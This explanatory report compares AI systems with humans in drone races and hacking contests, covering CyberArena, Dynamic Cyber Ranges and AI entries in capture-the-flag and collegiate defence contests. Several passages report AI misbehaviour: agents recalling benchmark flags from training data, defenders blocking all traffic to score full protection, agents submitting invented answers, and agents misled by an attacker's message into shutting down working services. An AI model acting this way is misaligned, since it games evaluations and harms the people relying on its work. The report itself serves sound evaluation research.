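DARPA planned the trials as preparation for flight tests with full-size aircraft. In 2023, programs flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. DARPA reported that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won. Although the tests showed that such programs could fly close-range manoeuvres in a real aircraft, which many sceptics of simulation had doubted, they did not confirm Falco's 5–0 win.

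### Drone races from 2019 to 2026

Drone racing avoids the problem of simulation because the drones are real and a crash ends the run. People and machines have also raced under several sets of rules. The races in the table took place on different tracks, so times can be compared only within a row.

| Race | Autonomous drone | Human pilot | What the machine used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 2019 | 11 s | 6 s | Four cameras, no GPS |
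| Indoor research track, 2022 | Won several heats and set the fastest time | Lost several heats | Stereo camera and front camera, with motion capture during training |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | Best time 16.59 s | Best time 19.14 s | One camera and motion sensors |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | Won 4 heats | Won 5 heats | Onboard cameras and sensors |

In the 2019 drone race, beating other machines was a poor guide to performance against a skilled human. Nine teams wrote software for identical drones and competed for $1 million. MAVLab, from Delft University of Technology, won in 12 seconds, 25% faster than the runner-up, according to Fortune (2019). It then finished in 11 seconds against Gabriel Kocher, a professional pilot, who took six.

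Lockheed Martin's *AlphaPilot AI Drone Innovation Challenge* confirms that Kocher, the human pilot, flew the same model of drone as the autonomous teams, so better equipment does not explain the result. TU Delft's *MAVLab world champion in AIRR autonomous drone race 2019* (2019) adds that the teams could not use GPS or help their drones during the race. A member of the second-placed team told the University of Zurich that beating the human pilot would have been impossible.

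The Zurich group's later drone, Swift, did beat champion pilots in 2022. The race was indoors, and the researchers had trained part of the software using a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone with external cameras. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how MAVLab won without such a system in Abu Dhabi in April 2025.

The Abu Dhabi races and the 2019 series had different organisers, but MAVLab won both. The Abu Dhabi rules allowed each autonomous drone one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and banned outside tracking. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), by another entrant, describes the main time trial as two laps of a 170-metre track. MAVLab won that trial against the other machines and then won a knockout tournament that included human pilots. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set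 a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) dates the race to November 2025, but Bahnam and colleagues give 11 and 12 April.

In the knockout, MAVLab's drone beat three human world champions. The official results list its times in the quarter-final (17.18 seconds) and semi-final (16.59 seconds), but no times for its opponents in those races or for either side in the final.

MAVLab's drone was clearly fast. Its best time was 13% shorter than the best human time in the knockout, 19.14 seconds, which was set in a heat that both pilots finished. Other human times were as slow as 24.07 seconds, but a pilot whose opponent has crashed has no reason to hurry. The missing times also show that these races tested reliability as much as speed. The control program that won the time trial had completed five of its seven flights and crashed in the other two because of motion-sensor errors.

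At least two other autonomous drones in the knockout recorded no time and lost to human pilots. The 2025 result is therefore evidence about MAVLab's drone, not about autonomous racing drones in general.

The two sides had more similar information than in the dogfight, since a human racing pilot also sees only the view from a camera on the drone. But MAVLab's software relied on a map of the track and on the known size and shape of the gates. According to the Czech group MRS, which also took part, teams received track maps and training data beforehand. Human pilots learn a course too, but Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that people can adapt to gates of a different shape without training, while MAVLab's software depended heavily on rectangular ones.

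The controls also differed. A human pilot sets the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate, and a flight controller converts these commands into motor speeds. Swift used the same kind of commands, but MAVLab's neural network controlled the motors directly, 500 times a second. This advantage is fair in a test of whether an autonomous drone can get around a track faster than one with a human pilot, but it matters more in a test of whether the program would fly better than a person with the same controls.

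### The rematch and the effect of unfamiliar gates

In January 2026 a human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi by five heats to four. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone lead in the early heats, flew cleanly behind it, and benefited when it crashed. In the last heat the drone hit a gate and could not recover.

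The institute that built the losing drone published this account. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher there, said Kim could recover from a fall during a race and the drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with its camera, and that air disturbed by a nearby drone could disrupt its sensors. Kim also complained of disturbed air, and said seeing the other drone in front of him made him nervous.

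This result does not show that machines had fallen behind again. A 5–4 score is to be expected in a close contest, since two exactly equal opponents in a best-of-nine match would need the ninth heat 27% of the time. TII's drone was also the faster of the two leading machines. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* gives its best time in the speed event as 12.032 seconds, against 12.832 for MAVLab's. A time trial counts only the fastest successful run, but in a head-to-head race each failure can lose a heat, and a patient opponent can wait for one.

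Races with several drones exposed another weakness. In 2025 MAVLab's drone, which had no way to detect other drones, flew into one and came third. In 2026 only one of four autonomous drones completed its race. Neither result is much evidence of how a drone performs alone, but a person who shares a track with several drones has to avoid them, and time-trial rankings do not measure that ability.

Another 2026 contest, the machine-only AI Grand Prix, bans changes to the hardware but gave teams no advance map. At the semi-final in California, they did not know exactly where the gates would be, Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*. One team's drone flew into the first gate at full speed. The Czech team Remānguys had its drone find one gate, fly through it carefully, and only then look for the next. One of the team's founders compared the result to a robot vacuum cleaner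 moving around a flat. Remānguys still finished ninth out of 15 and qualified for the final.

The Czech team's pace shows why readers should not apply the Abu Dhabi times to a course the machine has never seen. Because the team chose caution, its pace does not measure how fast the best software could fly such a course. No human pilots took part, and nobody knows how much the same change would have slowed them.

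### What to look up before comparing a winner with people

- How many of the tasks could a standard tool, or an entrant that did nothing, have completed?
- Which problems did the organisers leave out because software could not score them?
- Did people attempt the same tasks with the same time, tools and number of team members? Some recent hacking contests have ranked teams of very different sizes together.
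- Which facts did the machine receive that a person would have had to discover, such as exact positions, a map or the part of a program to search?
- How long did each side have to study the task and the opponent?
- Did both sides use the same equipment, and did the machine have more direct control of it?
- Could anyone restart or repair the machine during play?
- Would a crash, a collision or a faulty repair cost as much in the contest as it would in real use?
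- Does the result come from the best run, the average run or a series of head-to-head rounds, and how many runs failed?
- Has the same version of the machine also succeeded on a task or track that its builders had not seen?

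## Targets that stand still and opponents that respond

A hacking test is unrealistic if nobody defends the target, even when tools, information and time are equal, and most published scores for AI hacking come from tests without a defender. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes Cybench, a widely used one, as having 39 puzzles from four competitions. An agent works on each puzzle alone in a sandbox. Leading models now often solve more than 80% of the tasks in such collections, according to 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication. Two OpenAI models have also beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

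Anyone who applies these scores to a defended network assumes that people's reactions would matter little. In 2026, two research groups tested part of that assumption by giving the target an AI defender.

### What an active defender changes

On a fixed puzzle with a one-hour limit, an attack that takes 50 minutes to work out scores the same as one that takes two minutes. If a defender repairs the flaw after ten minutes, only the quick attack succeeds. The result then depends on the defender's speed as well as the attacker's skill.

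A defender can also shut out an attacker who has already gotten in. Changing a stolen password locks out the attacker who was using it, and rebuilding a server may remove whatever the attacker left there. A captured flag shows that the attacker got in once, but *CyberPersistBench* (2026) points out that it does not show whether the access would survive such changes.

An attacker on a defended network risks being noticed. Guessing thousands of passwords carries no penalty on a puzzle, but on a watched network it raises alarms, and the defender may cut the attacker off. In the attack-defence format, the attacker also has to divide its time between attacking and protecting its own services.

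Another weakness of fixed puzzles is that their solutions circulate. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison of the same agent on a fixed benchmark and in live competitions. The comparison found 71 cases in which agents recalled flags from training data instead of solving the puzzle.

However, tests with a defender are harder to score. *CWE-bench* (2026) argues that a successful defence has no equivalent of the captured flag, which proves that an attack worked. A repair may block one attack but not another, or it may stop every attack by breaking the service.

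What a test checks can change its conclusion. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested attack and repair separately on real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Both of these agents looked much better at defence: OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5%, while Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) ran AI attackers and defenders in 23 live attack-defence games. Defenders repaired flaws 54.3% of the time, and attackers got into the other side's systems 28.3% of the time, but the paper found no significant advantage for defence once defenders also had to keep their services running.

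### CyberArena's matches between agents

Researchers from the AI organisation 2077AI, three University of California campuses and elsewhere published CyberArena in October 2026. It sets two agents against each other in the attack-defence format. Twelve agents, each a language model paired with the software that runs it, played 466 valid matches.

Each match has three rounds of 20 minutes, and both sides defend the same kind of vulnerable service. At the start of a round, the platform plants new flags and cancels the old ones, but repairs carry over. To keep scoring, an attacker has to break in again, even if the defender has since repaired the service. An agent may rewrite its service's code or restart the service. Automated checks test the service's ordinary functions, so an agent loses points if it switches the service off or blocks all traffic.

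A side's score has three equal parts: the rounds in which it captures the opponent's flag, the rounds in which it keeps its own, and how well its service keeps working.

Playing every pairing on every task would have cost too much, so the researchers used 48 opening matches to estimate each entrant's ability at attack, at defence and at keeping services running. They then scheduled batches of 24 matches, chosen to reduce the uncertainty in the estimates most, and recalculated after each batch. The estimates account for the difficulty of a task, the type of flaw and the result of the previous round. Because entrants faced different mixes of opponents, their raw results are not directly comparable.

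GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with 68.5. The other nine scored between 56.3 and 67.1. The order of the top two is uncertain because Claude Opus 5 won three, lost two and drew three of its matches against GPT-5.6 Sol, and a simpler calculation from wins and losses put Claude Opus 5 first.

The researchers also had single agents attempt each of the 40 tasks twice, with no defender. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30. In the third round of matches on those 30 tasks, they captured the opponent's flag only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively.

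Models that solve the same puzzles can therefore perform quite differently against an opponent. But the defenders' repairs may not explain the whole drop, because other conditions changed too. In a match, the agents had 20 minutes a round and had to look after their own service. The researchers had also chosen the 30 tasks because all three models had solved them, so the models would probably have scored somewhat below 100% on a second attempt even without a defender. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the fastest defender, so Claude Opus 4.8 had to attack it, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not unless the schedule paired it with itself.

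In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 2.3 minutes to make its first repair, while the other entrants' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. 机器之心 describes a match in which GPT-5.6 Sol captured Claude Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and had repaired its own service by 1.2 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 independently found the same flaw and two variants, but it combined the three repairs into a single update that it didn't install until 18.9 minutes, and it captured no flags. Both models would probably have solved the task if it had been a fixed puzzle.

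Even the fastest defender, GPT-5.6 Sol, often failed to recover after losing a flag. It lost another in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the other defenders.

### What a relative score leaves open

机器之心 calls the CyberArena score relative, like an Elo rating. Whenever one side captures a flag, the other has failed to keep it, so the two sides' attack and defence points always add up to the same total. If both services work throughout, the two scores average 66.7 out of 100, however good or bad the agents are. Two agents that did nothing would each get 66.7, as would two that captured every flag and repaired nothing.

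The test is hard to outgrow because better attackers will meet better defenders. But without a human baseline, a score of 78.6 does not show whether an experienced human defender would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time or hardly ever.

Fourteen of the 40 tasks come from attack-defence contests that people have played, including DEF CON finals. Records of those contests might show, for comparison, how quickly human teams exploited and repaired the same services. However, the models' training data may have included published solutions to these tasks and to the other 26, which come from publicly known flaws in open-source software. An agent that remembers a flaw can exploit and repair it faster than one that has to discover it, so the results could be quite different with unpublished flaws.

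### The same networks with and without a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organisation's own computers.

The table shows what the attacker captured. Success meant capturing flags on the first two networks, where sessions lasted 60 minutes, and taking full control of machines on the others.

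| Network and defence | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one of them defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, one of them defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario A, a company network | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
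| Scenario B, a health provider and a government agency | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 machines in 6 h 53 min | 0 machines in 4 h 39 min |

The defenders got the zeros on the 30-machine network, the clearest apparent success for defence, by blocking traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. Nobody scored them on keeping services running, so this counted as full protection. CyberArena would have taken points off for it, and a real company could not work that way for long.

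On the company network, the attacker won against both defenders. One defender, Claude Opus 4.6, changed passwords across the network but left its own monitoring system poorly secured, which let the attacker back in. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that this defender cut the number of machines lost by 45%, from 11 to 6. But that comparison uses only one of two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker also took only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. They also report that the defender tripled the time to compromise, yet they date the attacker's capture of the network's account data to about four and a half hours in, well before the 12-hour session ended.

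The smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker on this network after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It then made few useful changes and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender, so early detection did not help much without an effective response.

In scenario B, the fall from 16 machines to none exaggerates the defenders' effect. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the 16 machines, while both defended sessions lasted less than seven hours. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took three machines in 4 hours 10 minutes.

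Claude Opus 4.6 did defend this network actively. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. But the attacker also took nothing when the defender was alias2-mini, which put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to protections already on the network, such as strong passwords. The same protections might have kept the attacker out for seven hours without Claude Opus 4.6.

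More runs would settle this, but each defender played scenarios A and B only once. The researchers say the variation between runs calls for statistical evaluation. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of the simulated cyber-defence benchmark CAGE 4, traces about 89% of the variation in one defender's results between episodes to the defender's own random choices.

The set-up also favoured the defenders. In scenarios A and B they started 30 minutes before the attacker, and they had administrator passwords and a full description of the network. Part of this advantage is realistic, because real defenders know their own systems better than an intruder. But the attacker set off thousands of alarms despite instructions to be stealthy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the defenders look better at detection than they were.

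The researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Several work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini and the agent software that both sides ran on, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks for scenarios A and B. Alias Robotics staff also co-wrote the study of 23 live games. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) had already called Jeopardy contests a solved game for well-built agents in another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*, and urged a move to attack-defence formats.

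*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* sometimes presents its results favourably. Its abstract says defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range omits the session in which alias2-mini lost 11 of 13 machines, and the trials with one defended machine, in which the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. But the paper reports these results in full, along with the durations and the failed sessions, so readers can check the summary.

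### How well an AI defender stands in for a person

A machine that responds is a harder test than a fixed puzzle in at least one way, because an attack has to work before the defender repairs the flaw. It may also be a harder test than a person, since few people could read an unfamiliar program, find a flaw and install a working repair in 2.3 minutes. If human defenders are slower, the 52% that GPT-5.6 Sol captured in the third round understates what it would capture from them in a 20-minute game.

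The speed is hard to compare outside such games. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues note in *ARENA* (2026) that organisations typically take days to contain a breach. Much of that time may pass before anyone knows about the breach. A CyberArena agent starts with the information that its service has a flaw and that an opponent is looking for it.

An AI defender may also resemble the attacker too closely. Models with similar training may look for the same flaws first, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did in the match where both found the same flaw. The defender would then repair what the attacker was about to use, and the attacker would look weaker than it would against a person who checked other things first. But the attacker and defender may also overlook the same warning signs. The attacker would then do worse against a person who noticed them than it did against the AI defender.

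CyberArena provides some evidence against a simple version of this worry, because entrants that were good at attack were usually good at defence too. However, models that were good at attacking a particular type of flaw were not reliably good at defending against it, except in cryptography. A defender with a good record against AI attackers may still have a weakness, since the record does not measure exploitability.

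A defender's strength can also depend on details unrelated to the attacker, such as the format of its records. Barbieri and colleagues gave two simple rule-based defenders records of the same simulated attack in three formats. Both detected all five stages every time, but in one format, one of them could not tell which program was responsible for two of the stages. A person using the same records might have similar trouble, or might quickly work out the connection.

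Adding a defender does not guarantee an informative result either. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes earlier 20-minute attack-defence matches between models, most of which ended in ties. In CyberArena, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 won 83% and 86% of their matches, while no other entrant won more than 59%.

### An experiment with human defenders

Researchers have compared people and AI agents as attackers. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ten professionals and several agents searched the same university network of about 8,000 machines for flaws, and the best agent outperformed nine of the professionals. A 2026 talk, *Establishing System-Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security*, proposes an arena for autonomous attackers and defenders. Neither would show how an AI defender compares with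 a skilled human defender.

An experiment to separate the explanations would use one version of one attacker and change only the defender. Every defender would get the same services, containing unpublished flaws, and the same access, preparation time and penalty for downtime. The organisers would assign defenders to sessions at random and not tell the attacker which defender it faced. The table lists the comparisons needed.

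| Comparison | What a difference in captures would show |
|---|---|
| No defender and a script that makes fixed security changes | The value of protection that does not react |
| The script and an AI defender | The value of reacting to the attacker |
| An AI defender at full speed and the same one slowed to a human pace | The effect of machine speed |
| AI defenders of equal skill, one from the attacker's model family and one from another | The effect of shared habits and blind spots |
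| An AI defender and experienced people with their usual tools | Whether the AI defender is a good substitute for people |

CyberArena's existing matches could give a first indication about model families, since the entrants included two Claude models, which ran in the same agent software, and two Gemini models. But the 466 matches average only about seven for each of the 66 possible pairings, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

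An experiment with people would need many more sessions than *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50% capture rate from a 30% one takes roughly 90 independent trials with each defender. For a human team, that is a feasible 30 hours or so of play if each round lasts 20 minutes, but 720 hours if each session lasts eight hours.

The short version would show how people and machines compare when both know that an attack is under way. It would reveal little about who notices a quiet intruder on an ordinary working day, because players in a 20-minute game are doing nothing else. Testing that would require long sessions, mostly legitimate network activity, and human defenders who don't know when, or whether, the attacker will arrive.

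## How AI entrants have placed among human teams since 2025

Few researchers have tested AI agents against human defenders in controlled experiments, but many human hacking contests now admit AI entrants. Mayhem finished last in one such contest in 2016. Since February 2025, AI systems have competed alongside people in more than a dozen, with results ranging from sixth place among over 1,200 teams to no points.

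### Results from February 2025 to July 2026

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025 but does not name the versions it used. Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, ran AI tracks at two contests on the Hack The Box platform. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) calls one of these the first public real-time match between fully autonomous agents and experienced human teams, though Mayhem had played human teams in 2016 with a little human help. CAI, an agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, entered both contests and three more, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe.

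| Date | Contest and format | AI entrant | Human field | Human help for the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | US western collegiate defence qualifier, live attackers | Claude | College teams | Staff supplied tools and could change prompts | 10th of 28 |
| Mar 2025 | PicoCTF, Jeopardy | Claude | Mostly high-school teams | Staff typed in some tasks by hand | 297th of 10,460; 32 of 41 tasks |
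| Mar 2025 | AI vs Human, Jeopardy | CAI and Claude | Open; 152 human teams solved something | None during play | 20th and 30th; 19 of 20 tasks each |
| Mar 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse, Jeopardy | CAI | Open; 8,129 teams registered | Staff paused it after 3 hours | 859th; 20 of 62 tasks |
| Mar 2025 | US western collegiate defence regional, live attackers | Claude | College teams that had qualified | Staff supplied tools and could change prompts | 6th of 9 |
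| Apr 2025 | PlaidCTF, Jeopardy | Claude | Open, expert level | Staff could change prompts | No tasks solved |
| Apr 2025 | DEF CON qualifier, Jeopardy | Claude | Open, expert level | Staff could change prompts | No tasks solved |
| June 2025 | Airbnb, Jeopardy | Claude | About 180 technology-company teams of up to five | Staff could change prompts | 39th; 15 of 30 tasks |
| 2025 | Dragos (industrial systems), Jeopardy | CAI | Over 1,200 teams | Staff paused it after 24 of 48 hours | 6th; 32 of 34 tasks |
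| Nov 2025 | UWSP Pointer Overflow, Jeopardy | CAI | 635 teams | Staff ran it for 24 hours in blocks | 21st |
| Nov 2025 | NeuroGrid, Jeopardy | 156 teams with AI agents | 1,337 human-only teams | People oversaw the agents | Best AI team 32 of 36 tasks; best human team 36 |
| Published 2026 | University contest, Jeopardy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a commercial agent | 95 people, mostly students | None in the main run | Score would have ranked 2nd; not an official entrant |
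| 2026 | BearcatCTF | Claw Stack's team of agents | 362 teams in all | None for 24 hours | 20th; 40 of 44 tasks |
| Mar 2026 | US western collegiate defence regional, live attackers | 30 to 40 Claude agents | Eight student teams | Two Anthropic research fellows fielded it | 5th of 9 |
| Apr 2026 | US collegiate defence final, live attackers | Up to 32 Claude agents | Ten regional champions | Little | 7th of 11 |
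| July 2026 | Codegate final, 24 hours | Agent by the university KAIST and the organisers | 20 finalist teams | Not reported | 18th |

It is unclear whether an autonomous system took part in DEF CON's 2026 final or, if one did, where it placed. The human teams there can be very large. Georgia Tech says several teams commonly merge into one, and one finalist, Blue Water, drew its members from six teams. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) reports that one Brazilian team had about 73 participants at the qualifier in May. UBC Computer Science's *UBC wins fourth consecutive time at world-renowned "Capture the Flag" hacking competition* (2025) reports that only twelve of more than 2,000 teams qualified for the 2025 final.

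Claude's results varied widely with the difficulty of the contest. It solved 32 of 41 tasks at PicoCTF, a high-school contest, but none at the harder PlaidCTF, 18 days after PicoCTF ended.

Codegate, a South Korean contest, ranked one AI system in two divisions. 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reports that it came 18th in the general division and second in the junior division. Twenty teams had qualified for the general division's 24-hour final, and 20 contestants under 19 played for 12 hours in the junior division.

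An AI entrant's placing can depend as much on the tasks as on the opponents. For the AI vs Human contest, Palisade and Hack The Box chose cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles that an agent could solve on its own computer. They aimed for a difficulty at which one of Palisade's agents would solve about half. Another Palisade agent, built on the coding tool Claude Code, solved 19 of 20 and came 21st. A week later, it solved 5 of 62 tasks at Cyber Apocalypse and came 2,496th. About two-thirds of those tasks required interacting with outside machines, which Palisade had not designed the agent to do. Much of the drop therefore reflects limits in the agent's tools rather than in the model's knowledge of hacking.

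### What "top 5%" is a percentage of

Palisade announced that the best AI team finished in the top 5% at AI vs Human and the top 10% at Cyber Apocalypse. These percentages are based on all registered teams, including those that solved nothing. The table also compares each entrant with only the teams that solved at least one task.

| Entrant and contest | Rank | As a share of all teams | As a share of teams that solved something |
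|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, PicoCTF | 297th | 2.8% of 10,460 | 4.5% of 6,533 |
| CAI, AI vs Human | 20th | 5.0% of 403 | 12.7% of 158 |
| Claude, AI vs Human | 30th | 7.4% of 403 | 19.0% of 158 |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | 10.6% of 8,129 | 21.5% of 3,994 |

The larger total overstates the entrant's performance because it includes teams that registered but never opened a task, while the smaller total understates it because it also excludes teams that tried and failed. At NeuroGrid, 958 of the 1,337 registered human-only teams attempted a task, and about 46% solved at least one. If that percentage refers to the 958, more than 500 teams tried and solved nothing. For most of these results, a fair percentage probably lies between those in the two columns.

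A percentile means very little in the hardest contests. Claude and about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF solved nothing, so one could rank Claude anywhere from just below the top 30% to last.

Published accounts of the AI vs Human contest also disagree about how many teams took part:

- Petrov and Volkov count 403 registered teams, of which 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one task.
- Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) describes all 403 as human and puts the number of active human teams at 150.
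- Anthropic counts 161 teams, eight of them AI.
- Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count 163.

The 403 is the number of registrations, and it must include the AI teams. The other totals are close enough that they are probably all counts of active teams. They differ partly because Petrov and Volkov list seven agents and treat Palisade's two as one team, while Hack The Box and Anthropic count eight AI teams. Adding eight to the 152 human teams gives 160, one short of Anthropic's total. The remaining differences are unexplained, but they hardly change the percentages.

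The ranks also reflect skill less than they appear to. Nineteen human teams solved all 20 tasks, so a team that missed one could place no higher than 20th, where CAI finished. Only speed separated the teams that solved 19. Claude started 32 minutes late because the Anthropic researcher due to launch it was moving into a new flat. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time.

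The Decoder reported Palisade's results under the headline *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. The agents outperformed most human teams, including most of the active ones, but not the 19 teams with perfect scores, several of whose members may have been professionals. Human players who kept pace with the agents told Petrov and Volkov that they had years of experience and knew the standard techniques for such puzzles.

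### Typical and best teams at NeuroGrid

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that Hack The Box ran in November 2025, allows a better comparison of typical and best teams because hundreds of human teams and more than a hundred AI teams attempted the same tasks. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%.

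Weak human teams account for much of the overall gap between AI and human teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one task, compared with 46% of the human teams. If the 3.2 figure is the ratio of average solves per AI team to average solves per human team, and the percentages cover the same teams, then the ratio among teams that solved at least one task is 3.2 × 0.46 / 0.73, or about 2.

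The human and AI teams also differed in who signed up. Casual players were unlikely to enter an AI team, because doing so meant connecting an agent to the contest platform. Some of the AI teams' advantage may have come from having more motivated or experienced people behind them.

At the very top, the order reversed. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that one human team solved all 36 tasks, while the best AI team solved 32. Even combined, the AI teams solved only 33.

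The best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best human teams, but among teams that solved at least one task, AI teams were slightly slower on average. A fast agent can lead early and then run out of tasks it can do. At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

CAI won NeuroGrid's $50,000 prize for AI teams with 41 of 45 flags. This is probably the same result as the 32 of 36 tasks, since some tasks had more than one flag and both scores are four short of the maximum. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present it as dominance over 155 AI teams and do not compare it with the scores of the human teams, at least one of which did better on the same tasks.

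The AI side was also not fully autonomous, since people oversaw the agents throughout. Help Net Security calls the teams "AI-augmented". The best combination of agents and overseers solved the 32 tasks, and the agents might have solved fewer alone.

### An agent that would have come second

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, measured how much difference human help can make. They held a 24-hour contest with 17 new tasks on a university campus and ran AI agents on the same tasks in parallel. They did not enter the agents in the contest, but compared their scores with the human teams' scores.

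Four agent programs were each tested with three Claude models. The best of the 12 combinations, a commercial agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 tasks and earned 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place. The run cost about $95, and the agent's running time totaled roughly four hours.

Second place is impressive, but it was the best result from 12 attempts to build a contestant. Another program using the same model solved only three tasks. It relied on a fixed set of tools, while the better programs could install what they needed and run commands directly. A low rank may therefore reflect poor elicitation, meaning a failure to bring out the model's full ability.

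Each agent also had up to three tries per task, with a larger budget each time. This was probably not a great advantage, since human players can also restart a task, but the score did not come from a single run.

Of the 41 people who joined the study, 17 had never played in such a contest and only three rated as experts. Most of the tasks were at university level, with two or three close to the difficulty of DEF CON. The agent's second place is therefore good evidence that it was better than a typical student team, but weak evidence of how it compares with professionals.

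Those 41 participants also had an AI assistant that offered the same Claude models the agent used, yet the agent still beat most of them. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the participants, who often gave the assistant vague instructions or too little context. Some low-scoring players repeatedly submitted the whole task, hoping for a better answer.

After the contest, the agent's developers had it retry the five tasks it had failed, with occasional help from them. It solved two, and would have come first with 5,700 points.

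One of the two was a program that opened a window and asked for a password. The agent's computer had no display, so the program would not run, and the agent spent its whole budget trying to fix that. A person told it to read the code instead, gave it a word list that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program. The agent did nearly all the work, but it would have failed without the person.

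The comparison with the human teams was also uneven, because the developers knew which tasks had gone wrong and the human teams had no second chance.

### Thirty agents against eight students

The US collegiate defence contests come closest to testing AI against people who respond. Each team defends a network while experienced hackers attack it and organisers hand out business tasks, such as writing a report. Claude has entered at least four times and has never finished near the top.

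Claude's first result, tenth of 28 in February 2025, probably overstates its ability, because the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. On the other hand, staff had accidentally given it an outdated tool for running commands. Anthropic calls this entry a preliminary experiment, and it is hard to learn much from it.

In the regional contest a month later, Claude came sixth of nine. It never logged in to one server, which showed every visitor an animated aquarium drawn in text. The animation filled Claude's context window, and Claude lost track of its task. A student would have waited for the animation to end or found a way past it.

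By March 2026 Anthropic was fielding 30 to 40 agents at once. At the western regional they competed against student teams of about six people and came fifth of nine, according to an attacker's account, *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026). The agents lost more points to attacks and outages than most student teams did. Qweary believes they answered more business tasks than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of the agents' answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

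The attackers also sent the agents a message suggesting that some of their own services and files could not be trusted. The agents soon began shutting down working services to remove intrusions they thought they had found. Qweary thinks the message influenced them, but an attacker had also just taken down their router, so the cause is harder to isolate. A puzzle contest would not have revealed this weakness, because nobody there tries to mislead the player.

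The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times report, covers the national final of a cybersecurity contest in April. A team of up to 32 Claude agents competed against ten student teams of eight, all regional winners. Dakota State University won, and the Claude team came seventh of 11.

An agent and a person are not equivalent units, so pitting 32 agents against eight students is not necessarily unfair. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and adding another copy costs far less than training a student. The count matters for judging whether one agent is as good as one student, but it matters less to a company deciding whether a group of agents could guard its network.

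In both regionals, Claude also did not have to defend some of the physical equipment, such as cameras, because its set-up could not connect to it. This made its task easier, but may also have lost it points. Qweary mentions that student teams lost points if they unplugged an industrial control panel, but does not explain how the organisers scored a team that never had one.

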